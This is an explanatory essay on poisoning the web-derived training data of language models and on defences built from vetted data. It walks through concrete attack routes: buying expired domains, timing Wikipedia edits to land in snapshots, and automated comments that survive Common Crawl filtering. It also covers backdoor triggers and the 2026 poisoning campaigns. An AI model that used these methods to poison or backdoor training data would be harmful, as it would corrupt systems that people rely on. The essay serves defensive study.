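# Controlling data poisoning from the public web by training on vetted data: methods, guarantees and assumptions

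## How web data reaches a model and how outsiders can poison it

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters some of a machine learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves in a way its developers did not intend. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are easy to target this way because developers train them on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish.

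One proposed remedy starts from a smaller body of text that someone has checked or has specific grounds to trust. This is the vetted set, which research papers also call the trusted, verified, clean or base set. The unchecked set is everything else, mostly web pages that nobody has examined individually. A developer might train on the vetted set alone or use it to limit how the unchecked set can affect the model. Both approaches raise the questions of how much vetted data the developer needs and what exactly the developer can guarantee by using it. Clean data contains no poisoned documents, whether or not anyone has checked it. A vetted set may not be clean, because vetting can miss poisoned documents.

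### From web page to training text

Collection begins with a crawler, a program that follows links across the web and saves a copy of each page it reaches. Few developers need to crawl the web themselves, because the non-profit Common Crawl publishes large crawls for anyone to use. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, the openly published corpus behind the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 models, and all of the documents in two other open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb.

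A saved page is HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page. An extraction program pulls out the readable text and discards menus and boilerplate. The text then goes through a series of filters. In Dolma 3, simple rules first drop pages from blocklisted addresses, documents that are too short or too long, and text with too many symbols or too much repetition. A language filter then keeps only documents that contain at least two very common English words and that a classifier gives a probability above 0.65 of being English. A quality classifier scores the remaining documents, and those that score above the threshold for their topic are kept. A deduplication step removes copies.

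All of these steps run automatically on whole documents. Quality classifiers usually learn from proxies for quality, such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value, and Graf and colleagues point out that these filters were not designed to detect an attacker's text. They may therefore accept text that is fluent but false.

Software then cuts the text into tokens, the units in which a model takes in and produces language. A short word is often one token, and a longer word is often split into several. Developers measure a corpus in tokens. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites a scaling rule under which a model with 500 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) would need 11 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person reading nonstop would need about 60,000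 years to read that much.

Developers use this corpus for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters to make the right token a little more likely. It repeats this across the whole corpus. Fine-tuning then shapes the model's behavior with a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions or refusals of dangerous requests. Developers may be able to read their fine-tuning data, but pretraining data is the hardest to vet, and a developer who discovers poison in it too late may have to train the model again from scratch.

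### What a poisoner wants

A poisoned document is a training document that an attacker has placed or altered to change what the model learns. Researchers measure the amount of poison by rate or by count. The poisoning rate is the share of training documents or tokens that is poisoned, and the poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents. Attackers usually have one of three aims, which require very different amounts of poison.

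Some attackers want to make the model worse in general. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, call this an indiscriminate attack and compare it to denial of service. They attacked simple linear classifiers and let the defender use anomaly detectors to remove suspicious examples before training. With 3% poisoned data, they still raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a classifier of film reviews from 12% to 29%. They did this partly by placing the poisoned examples close together, so that each looked ordinary beside its neighbours. The result is evidence against relying on anomaly detection to clean a dataset. It is weaker evidence about training on web data, since 3% of an 11-trillion-token corpus is 330 billion tokens, and a linear spam filter is very different from a language model.

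Other attackers want the model to repeat a particular false or slanted claim. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning* (2025) gives the example of someone who puts up many free web pages stating that eating lettuce cures cancer, in the hope that a model will repeat this to a user who asks about treatment. The article also describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation, and the resulting models became more likely to spread harmful content. Even a rate this small can amount to a lot of text, since 0.001% of an 11-trillion-token corpus is 110 million tokens.

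The third aim is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, phrase or other feature. Early demonstrations used image classifiers. The attacker added a bright sticker or a certain style of sunglasses to training pictures of one class, and the trained classifier then assigned pictures with that feature to that class, whatever else they showed. A language model with a backdoor might answer normally until a certain phrase appears, then produce nonsense or comply with a dangerous request. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor because the testers do not know the phrase.

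Koh and colleagues treat backdoors as a kind of targeted attack, which changes a model's output on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. Targeted attacks need less control over the training data than indiscriminate ones. In one case they cite, about 50 poisoned examples could cause an error on a single chosen test input.

### Datasets that change after someone has looked

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could get data into the training set. Carlini and colleagues criticized this assumption, citing a long list of papers that made it, and tested it on ten popular datasets.

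Split-view poisoning, the first attack Carlini and colleagues describe, exploits the way large image datasets are distributed. For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of a dataset such as LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, publish a list of web addresses and captions rather than the images themselves. Each user downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years later, when the content may have changed. Domain names are leased, and when an owner stops paying, anyone may take over the name and serve a different image from the old address. The attack is called "split-view" because the maintainer indexed one image and the user trains on another.

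According to a 2022 count of images on lapsed domains that were for sale, a buyer with $1,000 could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. The share was higher in older datasets because more of their domains had expired. In 2023, a buyer could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or of the similar COYO-700M for $60. Earlier experiments had found 0.01% to be enough for some attacks on models that learn from captioned images, but the attacker in those experiments could also rewrite the captions, which someone who buys a domain cannot do.

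Wikipedia and Common Crawl are distributed as complete snapshots that a curator takes at intervals. The expired-domain attack doesn't work on a snapshot after publication, but an attacker can target the moment when a page is copied. Volunteers revert vandalism on Wikipedia within a few minutes on average, so a false edit made at a random time will rarely end up in a snapshot. However, the official snapshot procedure went through the articles in a documented, linear order, and Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could predict when any article would be copied, down to the minute. In the attack they call frontrunning, an edit made just before that time enters the snapshot and stays there, even if volunteers later revert it on the live page.

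Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote. They notified the maintainers of all ten datasets, and the maintainers of six have since adopted the integrity checks they recommended. Their work showed that an outsider with a small budget could poison such a dataset, and that checking a page when it is indexed gives users little information about what they will download later.

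### Comment sections

Both of these attacks need a known target, either a published list of addresses or a site with a public snapshot schedule. Such targets are a small part of a language model's training data. Wikipedia, for example, makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues therefore studied the rest of the web, where the attacker owns none of the pages and does not know which ones a crawler will copy, but can leave comments under other people's articles.

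Their analysis, which they call HalfLife, follows a comment through the pipeline and estimates the chance that it is still there at the end. They began with 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. Next they took the saved copies of such pages, swapped the existing comments for short question-and-answer texts of their own (37.5 words on average), and ran the extraction tool that Dolma 3 uses. It kept 71.9% of the comments. Then came the filters. Of the pages that carried comments, 28.8% passed the simple rules, 40.4% of the remainder passed the language filter, and 47.1% of what was left passed the quality filter, which multiplies out to 5.5%. Deduplication made no difference. The whole chain is a product of three probabilities:

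P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of crawled pages, or one in 750, could carry an attacker's comment into the training corpus. The filters remove most pages for reasons that have little to do with the poison. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed, and Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between that rate and the rate for pages they had altered.

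They compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% and conclude that comments could touch more documents than all of Wikipedia contains. The first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second a share of a finished corpus. This difference does not weaken the argument, because filtering shrinks the total, and the same poisoned pages would make up a larger share of what remains. However, the comparison assumes that an attacker comments on every crawled page that has a comment section, which would require a very large number of comments.

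A less ambitious attacker would want to get a certain number of documents included. The number of pages to try is that target divided by the probability of inclusion. Earlier experiments had found 250 documents sufficient to plant a backdoor, and getting that many included would take a little under 200,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million to allow for lower inclusion rates, and consider that feasible with automated commenting.

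Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, in a far more organised way, but that text does not reach the training data. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before any scripts run. Scripts fetch the advertisements, so the saved copy has an empty slot where each one would be. A way to insert text that looks obvious to a person with a browser may therefore not work on a crawler, and one has to trace the pipeline to find out.

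Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues tested this step too and found that it removed poison made of unnatural strings, which an attacker might use to make a model produce gibberish. When the poison was a plain claim meant to shift a model's beliefs, about two thirds of it survived with its meaning intact. This is expected, since rewriting preserves meaning, and it suggests that slanted claims are harder to remove automatically. In small models that Graf and colleagues trained, such claims shifted preferences between rival companies, though later fine-tuning weakened the effect.

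The 0.13% is an estimate for one pipeline, and it is probably too high. To avoid harming real websites, Graf and colleagues simulated the injection on saved pages. They confirmed that a local copy of WordPress, the software behind 85.2% of the pages with comments, accepts anonymous comments by default. But a page that shows comments may require a login, hold new comments for a moderator or block automated posting, and a saved copy doesn't show whether it does. The 3.4% is the share of pages with visible comments, and the share that would accept a stranger's comment must be smaller. Commercial laboratories may also crawl and filter differently from Dolma 3, which could make the figure for their data higher or lower.

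### The campaigns of 2026

In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, a project that gives website owners links they can hide in their pages to lead crawlers to poisoned data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quoted the project's stated purpose, to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and relayed an insider's account that the data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The group's members reportedly work for large American AI companies. At the time, it was unclear how many sites would take part and whether AI companies could easily filter out the poisoned data.

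The Reddit community r/poisonai dates from the same month and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members invent news stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. One story claimed that President Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President Vance. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reported on 25 June that the search engine DuckDuckGo had presented the story as fact in an AI-generated answer. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 alongside an unrelated ABC News report, and DuckDuckGo complained of deliberate trickery before correcting the result.

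The rabies episode was a failure of search, and vetting the training data would not have prevented it. DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that the feature, Search Assist, scans the web for relevant content and generates a brief answer from it. One false page among the search results is therefore enough to produce a false answer, with no change to the model. The story also put the death on 7 June, and less than three weeks is very little time for a post to pass through crawling, filtering and pretraining and reach a finished product. AdNews's claim that DuckDuckGo's model had absorbed the story goes further than this evidence.

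None of this reporting traces a change in any model to training on either campaign's material. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* gives a reason to doubt that the campaigns would affect large commercial models, since their developers filter and review data before training; systems for hospitals or banks, with narrower datasets and fewer checks, may be easier targets. The campaigns do show that thousands of people are interested in poisoning models and that some will make the effort. Developers also can't count on the host sites to remove the material. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the content "is clearly satire". A human reader would recognize the satire, but an automatic quality filter could pass a deadpan joke because it is written in well-formed English.

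### Trusted data as a way out

If outsiders can get text into the corpus and automatic filters pass some of it, one response is to rely on text from sources that outsiders cannot reach. Koh and colleagues briefly discussed defences that use trusted data in 2018. They wrote that a defender who can collect a large amount of trusted data can solve the poisoning problem by training on that data alone, although collecting it may be expensive or even impossible. They also warned that these defences are especially vulnerable to an attacker who gets poisoned data past the people checking it. They left open the case most developers would face, in which they have a little trusted data and much more that is not trusted. They did not know whether a small trusted set is enough to defeat attackers while the model still performs well, which requires that the defence not reject good data merely because it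 differs from the trusted examples.

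## What it would mean to bound the effect of poisoning

A bound on poisoning is a guarantee that if an attacker poisons no more than a stated amount of the training data, some measure of the model's behaviour will get no worse than a stated level. The guarantee has to cover every attack within that limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet, so a developer cannot establish it by testing alone. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so a defence that survives all the known attacks may still fail against a new one.

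*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) limits the fraction of the training set that an attacker can poison, while *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) limits the number of poisoned examples. These limits are very different on a web-scale corpus, because a fixed fraction allows more poisoned documents as the corpus grows.

The choice of which behaviour to measure matters even more. A defender might try to bound the model's average loss on ordinary inputs, its error on a particular topic or claim, or its behaviour on inputs that contain a trigger the defender does not know about.

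### Average loss on ordinary inputs

Loss measures how bad a prediction is. The average loss over the inputs that people normally give a model describes the model's general quality, which an indiscriminate attacker wants to damage.

Steinhardt and colleagues derived a bound of this kind for simple classifiers. In their setting the defender removes outliers and trains on what remains. The attacker knows the defence and all the clean data, and adds ε poisoned examples for every clean one. The worst average loss the attacker can cause is then approximately no greater than the smallest value, over all the models the defender could train, of

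average loss on clean data + ε × largest loss on any example the filter would accept

The second term is small if the attacker can add few examples, or if the filter rejects any that could do much harm. The bound is approximate because it assumes that the dataset is large enough for training loss to predict test loss, and that removing outliers from the clean data barely changes the model. Steinhardt and colleagues calculated that adding 30% poison could not push the error above 7% for a classifier that tells handwritten ones from sevens, or above 10% for one that tells dogs from fish. Their filter used the true centre of each class, which a real defender would not know.

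No one has a comparable guarantee for the pretraining of a large language model, but there are measurements of how general quality declines. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, on web text with different amounts of poison mixed in. The poison consisted of invented chats in which the assistant answered with random characters or, in a second set of runs, with French translations of English documents. Each poisoned model had a clean twin with the same architecture, number of training tokens and training schedule. Halder and colleagues compared the twins' perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. The relative increase, Δ, approximately followed a power law in the poisoning rate ε:

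Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a determines how much a developer gains by removing poison. Suppose vetting cuts the poisoning rate to a hundredth of what it was. The damage falls to a ten-thousandth if a is 2 and to a hundredth if a is 1, but only to a tenth if a is 0.5.

Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth training objective would in general force a to be 2. Imagine the loss as a valley, with clean training ending at the lowest point, θ₀. A little poison tilts the valley, and the lowest point moves to θ_ε:

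θ_ε − θ₀ ≈ −ε H⁻¹g

In this formula, H is the curvature of the clean loss at θ₀, and g is the difference between the pull of the poisoned data and that of the clean data at θ₀. The parameters move a distance proportional to ε. Because the clean loss has zero slope at its minimum, a small step away raises it in proportion to the square of the step, so the damage is proportional to ε².

Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and over the course of training. They attribute this to heavy-tailed data, in which extreme examples are rare but still common enough to carry much of what there is to learn. They worked out the consequences in a toy regression problem where the chance of an example larger than t falls only as t^−q, and the learner clips examples at some size τ to limit the effect of poison. Clipping removes some of the clean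 signal, which causes an error of about τ^−(q−1), and the remaining poison causes an error of about ετ. The best choice, τ = ε^(−1/q), balances the two errors at about ε^(1−1/q) each. The damage is the square of this, ε^(2−2/q), so the exponent is 1 when q = 2 and approaches 2 only when extreme examples become very rare. The argument for an exponent of 2 fails here because the best clipping point depends on the amount of poison and grows without limit as that amount shrinks to zero.

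This calculation assumes plenty of clean data about every feature. If the learner has only a few clean examples of each feature, one poisoned example can outweigh them, and the exponent becomes q/(q+2), which is 0.5 for q = 2. Poison is then more harmful and harder to reduce to a safe level.

The argument is less secure for language models than for the toy problem. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a finite time has a similar effect to clipping, because the model learns some directions in its parameters very slowly. They found support for the heavy tail this argument assumes in a model with 168 million parameters, but have not tested several of its other assumptions. They also used higher poisoning rates than studies of targeted attacks do, and caution that the law may change at very low rates.

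Their curves measure general quality and don't show whether a model has a backdoor. Every poisoned chat contained the same trigger, but the curves come only from clean text, where the trigger never appears. A model whose perplexity barely increased could still have learned to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

### Error on a particular topic or claim

A bound on average error also limits the error on any particular topic, but the limit is looser for rarer topics. A topic that makes up a share p of all use contributes p times its error rate to the average, so if the average error is at most B, the topic's error rate can be as high as B/p. For example, if the average error is at most 0.1%, the error rate can reach 2% on a topic that makes up 5% of use and 10% on one that makes up 1%.

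The medical experiment mentioned earlier, by Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), shows that a general test can miss such damage. Misinformation made up 0.001% of the training tokens. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, the training dataset was the Pile, and an AI system wrote the misinformation. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that harmful completions rose by 4.8% at this poisoning rate while benchmark scores did not change. The increase is modest, but a hospital choosing a model by benchmark scores would have had no warning of it. Alber's team also tested a program that compares a model's medical statements with a database of known relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the malicious content. Such a check is possible because the defender knows which topic to protect.

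Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, separate the effect of false content from the effect of extra training. They trained some models further on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and gave others the same training with the true capitals. With 1,000 statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. In separate runs, they tested one of these models on MMLU, a general knowledge exam with 14,042 questions. Its accuracy fell by 4.39 percentage points after training on the false statements and ended 0.31 points below that of the same model trained on true statements, a difference small enough to be chance. Almost all of the decline therefore came from the additional training rather than the false content.

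To bound the error on a claim, a defender also has to decide what counts as an error. Tian and Rizoiu had a fixed program choose a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. After the model was trained on a false capital, the program chose that city more often, but only by 1.7 to 14.4 points, far less than the model's answers to direct questions would suggest.

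They also trained a model on real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. After this training, 15 of the model's 36 accounts of the fires mentioned arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Some accounts mentioned the arrests without the inflated number, so a test that looked only for the number would have missed them. The posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens, a much larger share than in the medical experiment.

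### Behaviour when a trigger is present

In Manoj and Blum's example of a backdoor, an attacker adds a special character to typical spam messages, labels them "not spam" and gets them into a spam filter's training set. The filter then learns to let through messages marked with that character. Formally, the attack succeeds if the trained classifier gives the attacker's chosen label to nearly all marked inputs that should have had the other label.

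As the B/p calculation shows, a bound on average error does little to prevent failures on rare inputs. Suppose a developer proves that a model's average error is at most 0.1%. The model could still fail every time on any set of inputs that makes up 0.1% of use, provided that it made no mistakes elsewhere. For a service that handles a billion messages a day, that is a million failures a day. An attacker's trigger would normally be much rarer. If it appeared in one message in a million, failing on all of those messages would raise the average error by only 0.0001 percentage points. To guarantee that the model failed on no more than a tenth of them, the developer would need to prove an average error of at most one in ten million.

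Even that would not be enough for a trigger that ordinary users never type, so that it contributes nothing to the average error over normal use. A bound on that average doesn't limit what the model does when the attacker uses the trigger.

Manoj and Blum prove that such backdoors exist for a large family of simple models. For example, a classifier might add up weighted features of a message, including some features that never occur in ordinary messages. The weights on those unused features don't affect ordinary predictions, so poisoned examples can set them without changing anything a tester would see. Manoj and Blum call this room for extra behaviour *memorization capacity*. They also identify learning problems with no memorization capacity, where this type of attack is impossible. Modern language models, with their billions of parameters, probably have a lot of it, although the theorems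 only cover classifiers with two labels and a learner that fits its training data perfectly.

A bound on triggered behaviour would have to hold for every trigger the attacker might choose, and such a bound is hard even to formulate. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) treats detection as a game in which the attacker builds a function that almost always agrees with the original but differs on the trigger. The trigger is random, because an attacker who could choose it could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor. Real attackers choose their triggers, so a guarantee proved for random triggers would not cover them.

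### The argument for vetted data

The case for using a vetted set to limit poisoning rests on some or all of five premises:

1. The vetted set contains no poison.
2. It covers the behaviour that matters.
3. Poison in the unchecked set differs from vetted data in ways that the defender can detect.
4. There is a limit on the influence of each unchecked document, or on the number of poisoned ones.
5. Clean data outweighs or erases what the poison taught.

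Different uses of a vetted set need different premises.

| Use of the vetted set | Premises needed |
|---|---|
| Train on it alone | 1, 2 |
| Mix it with unchecked data to dilute the poison | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Compare unchecked documents with it to find poison | 1, 2, 3 |
| Trust it fully and limit the influence of everything else | 1, 4 |
| Train on it last, after the unchecked data | 1, 2, 5 |

Training on the vetted set alone needs the fewest assumptions about the attacker. If the set contains no poison, poisoned documents have no effect on the model's average loss or on its behavior for any topic or trigger. The model's usefulness then depends on the set's coverage. When the vetted set is instead used to search for poison, poor coverage can lead to good documents being discarded. For example, a defender whose vetted set contains no poetry may throw out good poems as suspicious. Dilution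 needs a limit on the number of poisoned documents because no fixed amount of clean text can outweigh an unlimited amount of poison. A method that limits each document's influence can work with narrower vetted data because the unchecked set can supply the missing topics, although a topic that appears in only a few documents may then be hard to learn.

How strictly a premise must hold depends on the bound. A few poisoned documents in the vetted set would barely affect average loss. Bounding backdoors requires a cleaner vetted set, because 250 poisoned documents were enough to create one in earlier experiments, and they would be only 0.0025% of a vetted set of ten million. Narrower bounds also require better coverage. A vetted set with no text about vaccines might still give a low average loss, but it could not correct a false claim about vaccines in the unchecked set.

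Comparing training data with clean data can greatly help a defender detect poison, but it is not always enough. When Steinhardt and colleagues calculated the class centres for their filter from the poisoned dataset, an attacker with 30% poison could shift those centres and raise the error on handwritten digits to 40%. With the true centres, which are the averages of the clean data, the error could not exceed 7%. On film reviews, however, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even when the filter used the true centres, because text has so many irrelevant features that harmful examples can stay within the normal range. This difficulty is hard to avoid, since Manoj and Blum show that, under certain assumptions, learning a model without the backdoor is nearly equivalent to identifying the poisoned examples.

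Bounding the effect of poisoning involves limiting both the number of poisoned documents and the influence of each one. The number depends on what attackers can get through the pipeline, and a developer can only estimate it. The influence of each document depends partly on the training method, which the developer controls. Controlling that influence is what makes certificates possible. These are proofs that a given prediction cannot change unless the attacker poisons more than a stated number of documents.

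The last premise, that clean data overcomes poison, is plausible for claims that clean documents contradict but much less plausible for triggers. In Manoj and Blum's classifier, clean messages never contain the trigger feature, so training on them does not change its weight, and the number of poisoned examples that is enough to guarantee a successful attack does not grow with the number of clean ones. In experiments on language models, a nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough across training sets of different sizes, which suggests that the problem is not limited to simple classifiers.

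## What makes a set of data vetted

Every use of a vetted set described so far depends on the set containing no poison, or too little to matter. A developer can read all of a small set but has to trust most of a large one for some other reason. The developer may know who produced a document, have proof that it has not changed since someone trusted it, or know that it is older than the attack. None of these reasons completely rules out poison, and neither does reading the document.

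| Ground for trust | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Known origin | Who wrote, published or signed the document | Whether that source is honest and secure |
| Unchanged content | The document is identical to an earlier copy | Whether the earlier copy was clean |
| Age | The document existed before a certain date | Whether an attacker was already active |
| Inspection | A person or program found nothing wrong | Whether they would have recognized poison |

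### Known origin

A publisher of medical textbooks knows who wrote each chapter and has had an editor read it. A stranger who wants to poison the textbooks has to deceive the editor or break into the publisher's computers, which is much harder than leaving a comment on a website. A known origin helps mainly by keeping strangers out. It doesn't ensure that the text is true or protect against a malicious author or publisher.

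Governments have begun to recommend that developers keep records of where their data comes from. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency, the FBI and four other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies advise organisations to use authoritative sources where possible and to log the path that data takes through a system. Nobody should be able to alter old entries in the log, and anyone who revises the data should sign the new version cryptographically, so that others can check who made each change. For images and other media, the agencies recommend content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, but they note that these credentials do not show whether the content is true.

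The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), also lists provenance records and proof of integrity among the ways to reduce the risk of targeted poisoning, which it calls "notoriously challenging to defend against". Its broader cybersecurity guidance for AI, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is still a preliminary draft, published in December 2025. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists working sessions in April and May 2026 and gives the status as "Reviewing Comments".

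Records of this kind suit data that an organisation produces or buys, but most web pages have none. A developer can list trusted websites, though one site may carry text from many people. A newspaper's articles may be trustworthy when the comments below them are not, and the developer would have to separate the two before vouching for the articles. A trusted domain can also change hands. Carlini and colleagues consider any choice of trusted domains "ad-hoc at best".

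They suggest relying on consensus instead, for example by accepting a captioned image only if the same image and caption appear on many different websites. The joint guidance also recommends this. Requiring consensus would raise costs for an attacker who has to buy domains, but much less for one who can put up free pages or post comments automatically. It would also exclude true information that only one site has published.

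NSA and its partners say that organisations without the resources to check their data should not use web crawls at all until better ways of establishing trust exist. They also suggest that customers require suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. This is a weak promise because it covers only known material, so a supplier who had never looked for poison could honestly sign it. For the companies that build large models, the agencies describe filtering as "a best-effort endeavor" and say that it is not yet practical to prescribe exact methods.

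### Unchanged content

If a developer trusts one copy of a document, a cryptographic hash can show whether another copy is the same. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, a small change to the file gives a completely different one, and constructing a different file with the same string is infeasible.

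Carlini and colleagues proposed using hashes to defend against attackers who buy expired domains. When a dataset's maintainer indexes an image x, they publish its hash H(x) next to its web address. A user who later downloads an image x′ from that address keeps it only if H(x′) = H(x). If the domain's new owner serves a different image, the user's software discards it.

Hashes protect a dataset only if the download software checks them. Two of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, both collections of faces, already came with hashes. For each, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them. Carlini and colleagues therefore added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program behind 75% of the download requests they observed.

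Checking hashes also rejects harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, and downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Resizing or re-encoding an image is enough to change its hash, so many of the other 1.8 million had probably changed harmlessly. A user who required matching hashes would have lost two thirds of the original dataset. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more of the images. However, Carlini and colleagues reject them as a defence because an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

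The more basic limit is that a matching hash shows only that a page has not changed since the maintainer indexed it. If the page was already poisoned at that point, the poisoned version will pass the check. The check will also reject the corrected version if the page's owner later removes the poison.

Hashes add little to the vetting of crawled text. A developer can use one to confirm that a downloaded copy of Common Crawl matches the one Common Crawl published, which rules out tampering in between. But nobody had examined the pages when the crawler saved them, so the published copy is not a trusted original. The joint guidance gives this as one reason why web crawls are riskier than curated datasets.

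### Age

Older data helps a defender because other people have had time to find and remove poison from it, and because it cannot contain poison from attackers who started later.

Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimate that an attacker who timed edits just before a snapshot of English Wikipedia could have poisoned 6.5% of its articles, if editing limits and bans had not prevented the edits. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias were often more vulnerable because the timing of their snapshots was easier to predict.

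They proposed two changes, either of which would force a malicious edit to survive longer. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker would not know when to strike. Moderators of the English edition take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If the snapshot took 24 hours, the share of articles protected from a malicious edit would be about

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

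Alternatively, Wikipedia could take a snapshot, hold it back for a day and apply any corrections that moderators made in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues calculated that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikipedia should apply only trusted moderators' corrections, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

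Both changes work only if someone notices the edit. An attacker could choose a neglected article or a language with few moderators, or use many accounts to restore an edit each time a moderator removes it. Waiting also doesn't help against an edit that looks correct to human readers and affects only what a model learns.

Most websites have no moderators to remove poisoned content, but an attacker cannot poison data that someone collected before the attack began. Poison Fountain launched in January 2026, so it cannot have affected a copy of the web saved in 2020. The developer needs the saved copy itself, not just its old web address, and a hash to verify that the copy has not changed.

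Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, turned this idea into a formal model. Most theories of poisoning assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples. Wang and Feizi point out that no such limit may exist on the web, where an attacker can always post more. They limit time instead and let the attacker add or remove any number of examples within it. Two quantities describe an attack:

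earliness = end of data collection − date of first poisoned example + 1

duration = date of last poisoned example − date of first poisoned example + 1

Suppose a developer collects data through December, and an attacker poisons it in September and October. The attack has an earliness of four months and a duration of two.

In this model, attackers can choose when to publish, and can even delay a clean document by blocking it and uploading it again later, but they cannot set an example's date directly or backdate it. This assumption is reasonable for a news site that dates its own articles, but not for a page on the attacker's own website, which can display any date the attacker likes. Wang and Feizi mention that developers who collect data continuously can more safely use the date on which they first saw each item.

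Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains a new classifier each month on the latest n months of data and lets the k most recent classifiers vote on each prediction. An attack with an earliness of τ months can affect only the τ newest classifiers. The winning label is therefore safe if, among the older classifiers,

votes for the winner ≥ votes for any rival + τ

with one extra vote needed where the rival would win a tie. For example, take 24 classifiers and an attack that began in the last eight months. If 13 of the 16 older classifiers label a headline "politics" and three label it "travel", the attacker could turn all eight newer classifiers to "travel" and still lose by 13 votes to 11. This is a certificate for that prediction, and it holds however many documents the attacker posted in those eight months.

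A limit on an attack's duration works similarly, but an attack lasting τ months can affect up to τ + n − 1 classifiers, because each month's data is used to train n of them. Training each classifier on a single month's data minimizes this number.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, each in one of 41 news categories. With 24 monthly classifiers, they could certify a sizeable share of the predictions against attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier or lasted up to 6–9 months. Accuracy was slightly below the 54% they achieved without the defence.

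Including older data can lower a model's accuracy on some topics and raise it on others. When Wang and Feizi trained a classifier on the latest twelve months instead of the latest month, its accuracy on world news fell from 59% to 26%, while its accuracy on travel rose from 52% to 62%. World news changes quickly, and the extra examples were out of date. A developer who vets data by age may therefore get good coverage of stable subjects but poor coverage of current ones.

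The theorem is also far from a guarantee for a chatbot. It covers only a choice between fixed labels, and an attacker who kept posting for two years could affect all 24 classifiers. In the experiment, a language model called RoBERTa first converted every headline into numbers. The certificates do not cover RoBERTa's training data, and poison there could have affected all the classifiers at once.

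### Inspection by people and programs

Inspection is the only one of the four grounds that concerns what a document contains. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people and programs can pick a clean subset out of a poisoned dataset. The tests used images, where an attacker can change the picture, the label or both. One poisoned image in a vetted set of 100 reduced the share of poison that a leading detector caught from 99.95% to 3.11%, so the subset had to be almost entirely clean.

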